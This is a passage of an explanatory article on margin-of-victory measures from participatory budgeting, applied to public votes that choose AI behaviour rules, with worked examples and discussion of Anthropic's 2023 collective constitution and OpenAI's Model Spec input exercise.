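# How many approvals or cost changes would flip a collectively chosen AI behaviour rule: margin-of-victory measures for approval-based public input

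## Approval ballots, budgets and the four selection methods

A margin of victory measures how close an election came to a different result. It is easy to calculate in a contest between two candidates. If one beats the other by 100 votes, 51 voters switching sides would have reversed the outcome. The margin is harder to define when voters choose a list of items together, the items differ in size, and the list has a maximum length. Most work on margins for such elections comes from research on participatory budgeting, in which a city's residents vote on how to spend part of its public money.

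A similar problem has begun to appear in AI development. Some developers ask members of the public how an AI model should act, as Anthropic did in 2023 for a "public constitution". The result is a list of sentences, a few of which make the list only narrowly. A behaviour rule here means one such sentence, put to a public vote. A developer who plans to train a model on the list has reason to ask whether a few more approvals, or a slightly shorter wording, would have changed it. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed margins for a vote on behaviour rules, so applying the measures for city projects to these votes is a proposal. Judging it requires some knowledge of how ballots become a list.

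### Items, costs and ballots

In participatory budgeting, residents usually submit projects, officials check them and admit some to the vote, and residents then mark their preferences on a ballot (Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, 2023, *Participatory Budgeting*). Major cities in Poland must by law set aside no less than 0.5% of their yearly spending for such votes, and in 2021 Polish cities spent 627.5 million złoty on projects that residents had chosen. Estimates of how many cities use the practice range from hundreds (Kraiczy, Robinson and Elkind, 2025, *Streamlining Equal Shares*) to more than 7,000 (Frederick, 2026, *Participatory budgeting moves beyond the pilot stage in Albuquerque*).

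The vote has the same parts in every city. The ballot lists items, each with a cost, and the budget is the most that the chosen items may cost in total. On an approval ballot, voters mark the items they support, without ranking them or saying how strongly they support each one. Cities often cap the number of marks. Warsaw, for example, allows up to 15 for local projects and 10 for citywide ones. Some cities use points instead, but approval ballots are common and are the simplest to apply to a list of sentences about AI. A selection method turns the ballots into a list of chosen items.

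In these definitions, an item's cost can be any quantity with a limit on its total, not only money. For behaviour rules, it could be the number of words or distinct ideas in each rule, and the budget would limit the length of the finished list. If every item has the same cost, the budget limits only how many items can be selected.

Two items can have equal support when there is room for only one of them, so a selection method that returns a single list needs a tie-breaking rule. Researchers usually fix an order of all the items before anyone counts the ballots, and the item higher in the order wins the tie. *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) also studies a version in which the cheaper item wins. The choice of rule can decide the result of a small vote, though it may seem a technicality in a city with thousands of voters.

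A margin here is the smallest change of a given kind, such as added approvals or a lower cost, that would alter what the selection method chooses. Some margins are easy to calculate. Others are NP-hard, which means that a fast general procedure for finding them would also give a fast procedure for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. In an example from Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026), a completed Sudoku grid takes seconds to check but can take a long time to find. Either all of the tens of thousands of problems of this type have fast solutions or none does, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Nobody has publicly settled which is true, but most computer scientists expect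 that none does.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and researchers have still calculated margins for real elections. In *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) did so for the losing projects in 551 participatory budgeting elections, calculating some measures exactly and estimating others with repeated random trials. They judged these calculations feasible even for a city with tens of thousands of voters and hundreds of projects. The selection methods themselves are all quick to run.

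### Five behaviour rules and ten voters

The same paper contains an example with five projects, ten voters and a budget of 10, which is small enough to work through by hand. The table below keeps the costs and ballots but replaces the projects with five invented behaviour rules. Each rule's cost is the number of distinct ideas in it, and the finished list may hold at most ten ideas. Ties go to the rule that comes first alphabetically.

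| Item | Invented behaviour rule | Cost | Supporters | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | The AI should be honest, polite, patient, clear, brief, accurate and fair. | 7 | x1, x2, x3, y1, y2, y3 | 6 |
| b | The AI should warn users of medical, legal, financial and physical dangers. | 4 | z1, z2, z3, z4 | 4 |
| c | The AI should give sources, dates and opposing views on political questions. | 3 | y1, y2, y3 | 3 |
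| d | The AI should admit doubt and correct its own mistakes. | 2 | x2, x3 | 2 |
| e | The AI should avoid slang and jokes. | 2 | x1 | 1 |

All five items together would cost 18, so at least one has to be left out. The x and y voters both approve item a but otherwise approve different items. The four z voters approve nothing that anyone else approves.

### GreedyAV

The vast majority of cities use GreedyAV. It goes through the items from most to fewest approvals, accepting each one that fits into the remaining budget and skipping any that don't.

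Here item a comes first, with six approvals. It costs 7, which leaves 3. Item b has four approvals but costs 4, one more than is left, so it isn't selected. Item c costs 3, which leaves nothing for items d and e. The selected items are a and c.

Item c got in with three approvals while item b stayed out with four, so GreedyAV only roughly selects the most popular items. The four z voters, 40% of the electorate, approve nothing on the list. Boehmer and colleagues chose the example partly to show this, and the problem does not depend on unusual numbers. Baychkov, Brill and Peters (2025), in *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares*, describe a city where 60% of voters approve only infrastructure projects and 40% approve only leisure projects. GreedyAV would spend the entire budget on infrastructure. Kraiczy and colleagues observe that even 51% of the voters control all of the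 money if they support enough projects to exhaust it.

### GreedyCost

GreedyCost differs from GreedyAV only in ordering the items by approvals divided by cost, so a cheap item with few approvals can come ahead of an expensive one with more approvals. *Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) traces the definitions of both methods to Nimrod Talmon and Piotr Faliszewski.

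In the ten-voter example, the ratio is 6/7 (about 0.86) for item a, 1 for items b, c and d, and 0.5 for item e. GreedyCost breaks the three-way tie alphabetically and accepts b, then c, then d, at a total cost of 9. Only 1 unit of the budget is left, and items a and e cost 7 and 2 units, so the final selection is b, c and d.

Baychkov and colleagues treat the two greedy methods as one procedure with different assumptions about how much voters gain. The procedure ranks items by their supporters' total benefit per unit of cost. If a supporter's benefit from an item is proportional to its cost, as might be true of a bridge and a park bench, cost cancels out and items are ranked by number of approvals, which is GreedyAV. If every item is worth the same to a supporter regardless of its cost, items are ranked by approvals per unit of cost, which is GreedyCost. For behaviour rules, choosing between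 the two means deciding whether a sentence with seven ideas benefits its supporters more than a sentence with two. The case for this seems weaker than it is for bridges and benches, since a longer sentence may just use more words.

GreedyCost happened to serve the z voters here, but nothing in the method ensures that it will in other cases. When all the items cost the same, dividing by cost doesn't change their order, so the two greedy methods produce identical lists.

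### Phragmén

The Phragmén method is based on an 1894 proposal by the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén, which researchers later adapted to items with costs. This description follows *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2026). Each voter has a virtual bank account that starts empty and fills steadily at one unit of money per unit of time. As soon as an item's supporters together hold its full cost, they buy it and their balances fall to zero. Other voters keep their money. After each purchase, the method discards any item that no longer fits into the real budget, and it stops when no items remain.

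Under Phragmén, supporters who have not yet bought anything can afford an item at a time equal to its cost divided by the number of supporters. This is the reciprocal of GreedyCost's ratio, so the first item bought under Phragmén is always the one GreedyCost would accept first. Later selections can differ because voters who have just bought an item must start saving again from zero, which delays the purchase of other items they support.

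In the example, items b, c and d all reach their price at time 1, and b is bought first because ties are broken alphabetically. The four z voters spend all their money on b, paying 1 unit each. The y voters still hold 3 units between them and buy c, and voters x2 and x3 then pay 2 units for d. The supporters of item a would have had the necessary 7 units at time 7/6, but adding a to a list that contains b would bring the total to at least 11, which is over budget. Item e's only supporter would not have saved enough until time 2, and the list already costs 9. Phragmén therefore also chooses b, c and d.

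### Equal Shares

The Method of Equal Shares (Equal Shares for short) is the newest of the four. Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced it in 2020, and Kraiczy and colleagues list Wieliczka and Świecie in Poland, Aarau and Winterthur in Switzerland, and Assen in the Netherlands as places that have used it. Equal Shares also uses virtual accounts, but each voter receives an equal part of the budget at the start and nothing afterwards. Supporters who buy an item split its cost as evenly as their balances allow.

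The precise condition for a purchase is as follows. Write bᵢ for the money that voter i has left. An item p is affordable if there is a number q between 0 and 1 such that

Σ min(bᵢ, q × cost(p)) = cost(p),

where the sum runs over all the voters who approve p. In words, each supporter pays the fraction q of the cost, or hands over everything he or she has left if that is less, and the payments add up to the full price. In each round Equal Shares finds q for every affordable item, buys the item with the smallest q, and deducts the payments. It stops when nothing is affordable.

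The web page *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* gives an example with uneven balances. A project costs €50 and has five supporters, two of whom have only €5 left. Those two pay €5 each, and the other three split the remaining €40, paying €13.33 each. The value of q is 13.33/50, or about 0.27. The page also expresses this more intuitively, by counting each supporter who pays a full share as one vote and each who pays less as the corresponding fraction of a vote. The two who pay less count for 0.375 each, so the project has an "effective vote count" of 3.75. This equals 1/q because the payments add up to the full cost. The item with the smallest q is therefore the one with the most effective votes, among the items whose supporters can pay for them.

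Each of the ten voters in the example begins with 1 unit. Item a has the most supporters, but it costs 7 and they hold only 6 units in total, so they cannot buy it. Item e is also unaffordable, because it costs 2 and its one supporter has 1 unit. The other three items are affordable, with q equal to 1/4 for b, 1/3 for c and 1/2 for d. The z voters spend all their units on b, the y voters spend theirs on c, and x2 and x3 spend theirs on d. Voter x1 still has 1 unit but has nothing to spend it on. The list is again b, c and d.

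A second version of Equal Shares selects the item with the smallest payment per supporter, rather than the one whose supporters each pay the smallest fraction of its cost. Like GreedyCost, it assumes that all items are worth the same to those who approve them. On these ballots it makes the same three purchases in the same order, because b, c and d would each cost exactly 1 unit per supporter and alphabetical order breaks the tie.

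Each voter pays for items from a single account, so support for one item affects the chances of others. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* gives an example with eleven voters and a budget of €1,100, in which the method chooses a bike path, a playground and a children's library. One voter then switches one approval from the bike path to an outdoor gym. The bike path costs €700, and its six remaining supporters have only €600, so they can no longer buy it. The method chooses the gym first instead, which leaves its supporters with part of their money and changes the later choices. The winners are now the gym, a park and the playground. One voter's switch has replaced two of the three winners, including the library, even though that voter did not change their vote on it.

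### The completion step

In practice, Equal Shares often leaves much of the budget unspent. Voter x1 shows why. That voter approves two items, but neither item's supporters have enough money between them to buy it, so x1's money goes unspent. This happens more often when voters approve fewer items. The web page *Completion of the Method of Equal Shares* reports simulations with data from Warsaw in which the method spends about 60–70% of the budget, and more than 90% when only voters who marked at least eight projects are counted.

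Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) found lower figures across seven Polish cities, an average of 50% when each district voted separately and 32% when all of a city's projects competed in one vote. Some of those cities let a voter choose only one local and one citywide project, which probably accounts for part of the gap. This suggests that a vote on behaviour rules would leave less of its budget unused if participants marked many sentences rather than one or two.

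A completion step spends the money that Equal Shares leaves over. The standard one raises every voter's starting allowance by one unit, reruns Equal Shares from the beginning, and repeats. It stops when no further item fits into the real budget, or when the next increase would produce a list that exceeds it, in which case the last list within the budget stands. Wieliczka and Aarau used this procedure. In the Polish simulations, it raised spending to 88% of the budget for district votes and 98% for citywide ones. A city can also spend the remainder using a greedy method. In most of their experiments, Boehmer and colleagues start Phragmén from voters' remaining balances when Equal Shares ends.

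The standard procedure has weaknesses of its own. It creates virtual money that is never used, and if the increase is large, some voters end up spending far more than others, which undermines the equality that the method starts from. It can also stop too early. Kraiczy and colleagues found a real vote in which a larger allowance added an asphalt project and pushed the total over the budget, so the procedure stopped with less than 15% of the money spent. If it had continued, a gravel project would have replaced the asphalt one and spending would have reached 60%.

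As that case suggests, completing a list by raising allowances can replace items as well as add them. Larger allowances could do the same in the ten-voter example. If each voter had 7/6 of a unit, the six supporters of item a could just afford it, and with all six paying equally it would be selected first. The z voters would still buy b, so the list would be a and b, at a cost of 11. However, the original list of b, c and d leaves only one unit, and every item costs more than that, so none of the completion steps described above changes the list.

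### What makes a method proportional

Unlike the greedy methods, Phragmén and Equal Shares are proportional methods, designed to give groups of like-minded voters influence in line with their size. This may or may not be what a developer should want for behaviour rules. In the ten-voter example, the difference affects which voters get none of the rules they approved.

| Selection method | Chosen items | Budget used | Voters who approve no chosen item |
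|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyAV | a, c | 10 | z1, z2, z3, z4 |
| GreedyCost | b, c, d | 9 | x1 |
| Phragmén | b, c, d | 9 | x1 |
| Equal Shares | b, c, d | 9 | x1 |

Researchers have defined exact conditions for a group's influence to be proportional to its size. A strong one is Extended Justified Representation. It applies to any group of voters who all approve the same set of items and whose proportional share of the budget could pay for the whole set. At least one member of the group must then approve at least as many of the chosen items as the set contains. Kraiczy and colleagues report that Equal Shares always meets this condition, in the version that values all items alike, but that Phragmén does not always do so.

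For the ten voters, the condition allows only one list. The four z voters have a claim to 4 units, which is the cost of item b, so at least one of them must approve something on the list. Item b is the only item any of them approves, so the list must include it, which leaves no room for item a. The three y voters have a claim to 3 units, the cost of item c, and without a, only c can satisfy them. In the same way, x2 and x3 have a claim to item d. Voter x1, the only supporter of item e, has a claim to 1 unit, but e costs 2, so the condition does not require e. GreedyAV's list fails the condition because it leaves out b. GreedyCost and Phragmén satisfy it on these ballots, though neither is guaranteed to do so on others.

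## How public input has selected AI behaviour rules so far

The best-documented public vote on AI behaviour rules took place in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the vote in enough detail to compare it with a city's budget vote. The aim was to draw a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, from the public. During training, the model compares pairs of possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic's developers had chosen the company's usual list, which the researchers call the Standard constitution.

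### Who voted, and on what

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company and matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and also discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. They expected the filter to cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the sample probably leaned towards people with some interest in AI.

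Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They could vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding any, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The paper gives the average as 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people is about 38 each. The figure of 34 may have come from dividing the votes by the 1,127 statements instead.

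Moderation left only 275 statements. Using criteria set in advance, the researchers removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. Where possible they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." They also removed requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity. The remaining statements received an average of at most 139 votes each, counting every vote cast, and a typical participant voted on about one statement in seven.

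### Scoring by group-aware consensus

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that rewards agreement between people who otherwise vote differently, rather than by counting approvals, which would have been simplest. To calculate the score, Polis first places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people with similar votes are close together. It then divides the map into clusters, in this case two, which it treats as opinion groups.

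The score of a statement s is

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s),

where the product runs over the opinion groups g, and P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a randomly chosen member of group g agrees with s. It has to be an estimate because most members of a group never voted on any given statement. With two groups, the score is one group's rate of agreement multiplied by the other's. It is 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees and 1 if everybody in both does. A "Pass / Unsure" vote is not agreement, so by this definition it lowers the score as much as a "Disagree".

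The paper lists 708 participants in group A and 386 in group B, a total of 1,094. That is 92 more than the 1,002 people in the sample, and the paper does not explain the difference. The difference matters little for the scores, which depend on rates of agreement, but anyone counting how many voters could have changed the result should use the released voting data instead of the printed totals.

Multiplying the groups' agreement rates can reverse the ranking that a simple count would give. Suppose all of group A, 70% of group B, and about 89% of participants overall agree with a statement. Its score is 1 × 0.7 = 0.70. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with has less overall support but a higher score, 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74.

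### The limit of 95 ideas

The researchers decided how many public statements to include by matching the number of distinct ideas in the Standard constitution, which they counted as 95. They did this because they had not modified their training algorithms and thought the algorithms were more likely to work on a list of similar length and density. Two people separately broke the public statements down into ideas and then resolved their disagreements. The team added statements in descending order of score until the list held 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.

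Of the two invented statements above, the one with 86% agreement in both groups would have made the list, and the one with 89% agreement overall would not. Agreement of 85% in both groups gives a score of 0.7225, almost exactly the cut-off. The real scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96 with a median of 0.70, so fewer than half of the 275 statements made the list. The median is close enough to the cut-off that random error could have determined whether some statements were included.

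Huang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing made 95 the correct number. They could have matched the 58 principles in the Standard constitution, which would have made the public constitution 17 principles shorter than the 75 it ended up with. They could also have kept every statement and given the higher-scoring ones more weight in training, so that there was no cut-off for statements to narrowly pass or miss.

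After the selection, three people merged repetitive statements, and the team reworded the results as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became the principle about the most respectful response. Anthropic then trained a model on the 75 principles.

The paper also gives examples of statements that failed. "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister" had too little support overall. Two others failed because the opinion groups disagreed about them. One put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both came from the researchers' own starting set. The paper gives no scores for these examples, so a reader cannot tell whether any of them came close to passing.

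*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", because the chosen principles govern the model even when the person using it disagrees with them. The same would be true of any single list. But a bare majority was not enough to get a statement chosen. Neither group's rate of agreement can exceed 1, so a score of 0.723 requires estimated agreement of at least 72.3% in each group. About 15% of participants, spread evenly across both groups, could keep a statement off the list by not agreeing with it, as could about 10% if they all belonged to the smaller group. Minorities therefore had considerable power to block statements, although they could not add their own to the list.

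### How closely this resembles a budgeted selection

Anthropic and its partner did not present the process as participatory budgeting, but its parts match those of a budget vote fairly well.

| Part of a budget vote | Counterpart in the 2023 process |
|---|---|
| Item | A statement that survived moderation |
| Support for the item | Its group-aware consensus |
| Cost | The number of ideas in it |
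| Budget | 95 ideas |
| Selection method | Highest score first, up to the limit |

This is close to GreedyAV, with group-aware consensus instead of the number of approvals. It is less like GreedyCost, because the researchers did not divide a statement's score by its number of ideas. A two-idea statement with a score of 0.80 ranked above a one-idea statement with 0.79, although it used twice as much of the budget.

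The researchers' procedure differs from GreedyAV in several ways. GreedyAV skips items that do not fit, whereas a single cut-off score suggests that the researchers stopped when they reached the limit. In the ten-voter example, stopping at the first item that did not fit would have selected only item a and left out item c. With 95 places and mostly short statements, the difference would affect only the last few places, but margins are smallest there.

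Costs also work differently. A city project costs the same whatever else the city builds, but the 2023 limit applied to *different* ideas, so a statement that repeated an idea already on the list presumably used none of the limit. For instance, participants submitted both "AI should never control humans" and "AI should not rule human", which the researchers later merged. Whichever came second would have used little or none of the budget. The researchers also did the counting after the vote, so participants never saw a cost or a budget and had no reason to ration their approvals.

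GreedyAV and the 2023 process differ most in how a single vote affects the result. Under GreedyAV, one more approval always adds one to an item's count. In the 2023 process, a vote's effect depends on which opinion group the voter belongs to, how many members of that group voted on the statement, and how much the other group agrees with it. The process also forms the groups from the votes, so one changed vote could in principle move a participant to the other group and alter the scores of statements on which nobody changed their vote.

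One could still calculate a margin, but only after deciding what to hold fixed. The simplest version would hold the moderation decisions, idea counts and opinion groups fixed and vary only the votes on the 275 statements.

### OpenAI's comparison with its Model Spec

OpenAI has used public input less directly. Its Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, August 2025) describes an exercise with over 1,000 participants living in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all participants had to be able to read English. OpenAI had previously run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

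These participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because the ideal response might be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking, but they did not vote on behaviour rules. A reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

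OpenAI turned the largest disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, a researcher read the participants' responses and drafted changes, and a reasoning model assessed whether the participants' written explanations supported each draft. In the second, a reasoning model drafted the changes, and the Model Spec Ranker tested which of them would bring the Spec closer to the participants' rankings. OpenAI then reviewed all the proposals internally, weighing public preferences against safety policy, product plans and risks that the data could not reveal, such as large-scale manipulation. It adopted some changes, deferred others and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not check the final wording with the participants.

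Under one adopted change, the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows political content on any topic if it is written for a broad audience and does not exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, many participants also wanted the models to write more political content tailored to particular audiences, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the proposal on tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale political targeting, and deferred the one on erotica until it had better safeguards. The October Spec still bars targeted political manipulation and restricts erotica to specific circumstances.

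Those two proposals show why an advisory process has no vote margin in the strict sense. A margin requires that the ballots determine the list, and in OpenAI's exercise they did not. More support for tailored political content would not have answered the company's objection to it, and OpenAI published no level of support that would oblige it to adopt a proposal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the whole document, in which public feedback informs the Spec but staff from across the company approve the final updates.

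The 80% figure measures how often two sets of rankings matched, not how close any proposal came to adoption, so it is not a margin either. For the automated route, one could calculate how many participants' rankings would have to change before a proposal no longer improved agreement with the Spec. This would be the closest thing to a margin, but only for reaching the review, which could still accept or reject the proposal. The researchers in the 2023 process also used judgement to moderate statements and count ideas, but after that the votes decided which statements were included.

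### Public input through AI agents in 2026

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a large exercise that was even less like a vote. It tested AI agents that interview a person and then speak for them in a policy discussion with other agents. In early trials with simulated people, the agents drafted policies in ordinary sentences and agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round.

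To get lasting disagreement, the researchers gave the agents a fixed budget to divide among four priorities. For privacy, these were consent to the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data. Simulated people are weak evidence about real ones, but the result fits the high scores of 2023, since people can easily accept almost any well-meaning statement about AI when they don't have to give up another one.

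The researchers then ran the budget exercise with 746 human participants. Each person took part separately, alongside AI agents playing invented people, so the 746 never made a joint decision. The result was also a set of percentages, so no priority was simply chosen or rejected.

Anthis and colleagues measure how closely a group's budget matches what each person wanted. They add up the differences between the two sets of percentages, halve the total and subtract it from 100. Someone who wanted to split the budget 40, 30, 20 and 10 across four priorities but got 25 for each would score 80. In 5,947 discussions with simulated people, the match improved when a person told their agent to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. The outcome therefore depended on how people instructed their agents as well as on what they wanted. Approval ballots avoid this problem because every mark counts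 the same.

None of these exercises appears to have a published margin, although Huang and colleagues released the anonymised votes from 2023 and the code they used to create the constitution.

### AI development as a series of elections

Recent research supports analysing such exercises as elections. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that collective decisions arise at every stage of building an AI system. It proposes studying them with social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Niclas Boehmer also co-wrote the studies of participatory budgeting margins mentioned earlier.

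The paper matches each stage of development to a known type of voting problem. Choosing a model's architecture is like electing a single winner. When people disagree about a numerical limit, such as how much bias a system can have and still be deployed, taking the median of their answers reduces the influence of extreme or strategic votes. Choosing the mix of training data means dividing a whole into shares. Selecting a constitution is multi-winner voting, in which voters choose several values from a larger set and the winning values make up the constitution.

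From this standpoint, Bachmann and colleagues criticise the 2023 process because it "provides no formal guarantees" and makes no use of established results. A formal guarantee is a proof that a selection method has some property whatever the ballots contain. One such property is Extended Justified Representation, which one version of Equal Shares always satisfies. Group-aware consensus has no comparable guarantee. Suppose a fifth of each opinion group agrees with a set of statements that everyone else rejects. Each statement would score 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and none would be selected. Under Extended Justified Representation, those people would have a claim to a fifth of the budget, or 19 ideas.

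A developer might reasonably decline to grant that claim. If the aim is a list that almost everyone can accept, a score that requires agreement in both groups works better than a proportional method. But the 2023 process did not guarantee such broad agreement. The minimum of 72.3% in each group depended on where the 95th idea happened to fall. With a longer Standard constitution, or more divided participants, the same procedure would have accepted statements with much less support.

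Bachmann and colleagues offer a framework but no new selection method or empirical study. They suggest replacing yes-or-no properties with measurements, such as how often people would have got a better result by not stating their preferences. Vote margins would fit among these measurements. However, multi-winner voting as they define it selects a fixed number of candidates, whereas the 2023 limit applied to ideas, and some statements contained more ideas than others. Participatory budgeting covers that case because its items can differ in cost.

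## First view: count the fewest approvals that would flip the result

The simplest way to describe a near miss is to count how many more approvals a behaviour rule needed to get on the list. A rule that was two approvals short came close, unlike one that was two hundred short.

Everyone who voted already understands the unit, and anyone who holds the ballots can check the claim by making the two changes and running the selection method again. Because the figure is a minimum, it also limits what an organised group could have done. If the margin is 40, a group that controls fewer than 40 approvals could not have altered the list, whichever approvals it changed. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (2017) applies the same reasoning to mistakes, and proposes comparing any fault discovered with the margin to see whether it could have produced the wrong winner.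 An organiser who discovers 15 faulty approvals in a vote with a margin of 40 can let the list stand without working out which items those approvals favoured.

The limit applies to approvals, though, and one person can change several. In the ten-voter example, item b needs three more approvals to win under GreedyAV. But two people could make it win by switching their approval from item a to item b, which would put b ahead by six approvals to four.

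A rough calculation suggests that two changed votes may have been enough to put a mid-ranked statement into the constitution in 2023. It assumes that the statement drew 139 votes, about the average, with about 90 from opinion group A and 49 from group B, in proportion to their size. It also assumes that both groups agreed with the statement at the same rate and that it scored the median of 0.70. If two members of group B had voted "Agree" instead of "Disagree", the score would have risen to about 0.73, just above the cut-off of 0.723. The same change by three members of group A would also have been enough. The calculation treats the cut-off and the opinion groups as fixed, and nobody has published the real figures.

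### From one winner to many

The idea comes from elections with a single winner. *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Xia, 2012) explains that election officials in the United States audit results by comparing a random sample of electronic votes with paper copies. The larger the margin of victory, the fewer votes they need to compare. Xia shows that the margin is easy to calculate when voters approve candidates and the one with the most approvals wins.

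The margin is harder to calculate for instant-runoff elections, in which voters rank the candidates and the count repeatedly eliminates whoever is last. Blom, Teague and colleagues, in *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (2016), describe the 2011 contest for the Australian seat of Balmain. The last two candidates finished 2,477 votes apart, so reversing the final round would have taken 1,239 changed votes. But in an earlier round only 775 votes had separated the Greens from Labor, and the true margin was at most 388, less than a third of the final-round figure.

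Finding the true margin in instant-runoff (IRV) elections is NP-hard. Magrino, Rivest and Shen (2011) developed an early exact method in *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections*. When Blom and colleagues ran it on 29 American elections, it solved 26 but had not finished the other three after 72 hours. Blom and colleagues' own method took less than six seconds on every election they tried.

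Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon (2017), in *Bribery as a Measure of Candidate Success*, applied the idea to losing candidates in elections with several winners. ("Bribery" is the field's name for any problem about the cheapest way to change votes.) In their example, nine voters elect two of four candidates, who receive 7, 5, 4 and 1 approvals. If ties go in the last candidate's favour, that candidate could win a place with 4 added approvals. Using only deletions would take 7, because both the second and the third candidate would have to fall to one approval. Moving approvals from one candidate to another on the same ballot would take only 3 moves. The count of deletions is less intuitive but contains extra information, since it grows with the number of rivals between the loser and a place.

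### Adding approvals to a losing item

Boehmer and colleagues extended this approach to items with costs in their study of project performance, published in final form in 2024. The extension is straightforward for GreedyAV. In the ten-voter example, item e has one approval. After GreedyAV accepts item a, 3 units of the budget remain, and item c uses all of them, so e must come before c to be accepted. Since c has three approvals and wins ties with e, e needs four approvals, three more than it has. It doesn't matter which voters add them.

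Under a proportional method it can make a great deal of difference, because new supporters are useful only if they still have money when the item needs it. Boehmer and colleagues therefore define three measures for a losing item:

- The optimist measure is the smallest number of added approvals that gets the item chosen if they come from the best possible voters.
- The pessimist measure is the smallest number that gets it chosen whichever voters they come from.
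- The 50% measure is the smallest number that gets it chosen at least half the time if they come from voters picked at random.

The optimist measure can never exceed the 50% measure, which can never exceed the pessimist measure.

Item e shows how to calculate them for Equal Shares. The method buys b, then c, then d, at q values of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. If e had m supporters who each still held their full unit, its q would be 1/m. Item e loses ties to the other three items, so it needs five such supporters to be bought before b, four before c, and three before d. Voter x1, who never spends anything, already supports e. The other nine voters fall into three groups according to how much money they have at each point.

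| Voters | Before b is bought | Before c is bought | Before d is bought | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2, x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y1, y2, y3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| z1, z2, z3, z4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimist measure is the smallest number of new supporters needed to get ahead of any one purchase, recruiting the richest available voters each time. Getting ahead of b takes four new supporters, and getting ahead of c takes three. Getting ahead of d takes only two, but by then x2 and x3 are the only possible recruits with any money. The optimist measure is therefore 2.

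The pessimist measure calls for the opposite search. One looks for the largest group of new supporters that would still leave item e losing at every stage, and adds one. Checking every possible group would be hopeless in a city with thousands of voters. Boehmer and colleagues avoid this by putting voters with the same history of balances into one group, as in the table, because such voters are interchangeable. The only thing left to decide is how many to take from each group. Let X, Y and Z be the numbers of new supporters from the x, y and z voters. Item e keeps losing as long as

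X + Y + Z ≤ 3, X + Y ≤ 2, and X ≤ 1.

The first condition keeps e behind b, the second keeps it behind c and the third keeps it behind d. The largest total that satisfies all three is 3. An example is three z voters, who spend everything on b before they can help e. The pessimist measure is therefore 4.

Real elections produce longer lists of such conditions, called integer linear programs, which standard software can solve. If Phragmén chooses k items, there can be up to 2ᵏ groups of voters, since each voter either did or did not pay for each item. In practice there are far fewer, and computing the pessimist measure took under 20 seconds in 95% of the elections that Boehmer and colleagues studied. They prove that deciding whether the measure reaches a given number under Phragmén is as hard, in the worst case, as the NP-hard problems described earlier, and they suspect the same is true of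 Equal Shares.

For the 50% measure, they add approvals to randomly chosen voters, rerun the selection method 100 times, and raise the number of approvals until the item wins at least half the trials. The ten-voter example is small enough to count every case. Of the 36 possible pairs of new supporters for item e, only x2 and x3 together get it chosen. Of the 84 possible groups of three, 14 get it chosen, and every group of four does. Item e's chance of winning is therefore 3% with two new supporters, 17% with three and 100% with four, so its 50% measure is 4, the same as its pessimist measure.

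All of this comes from the order in which Equal Shares spends voters' money. Phragmén is simpler on these ballots, because any two new supporters are enough for item e. Together with x1, they would have the 2 units they need to buy it at time 2/3, and no other item could be bought before time 1.

### New voters and rival items

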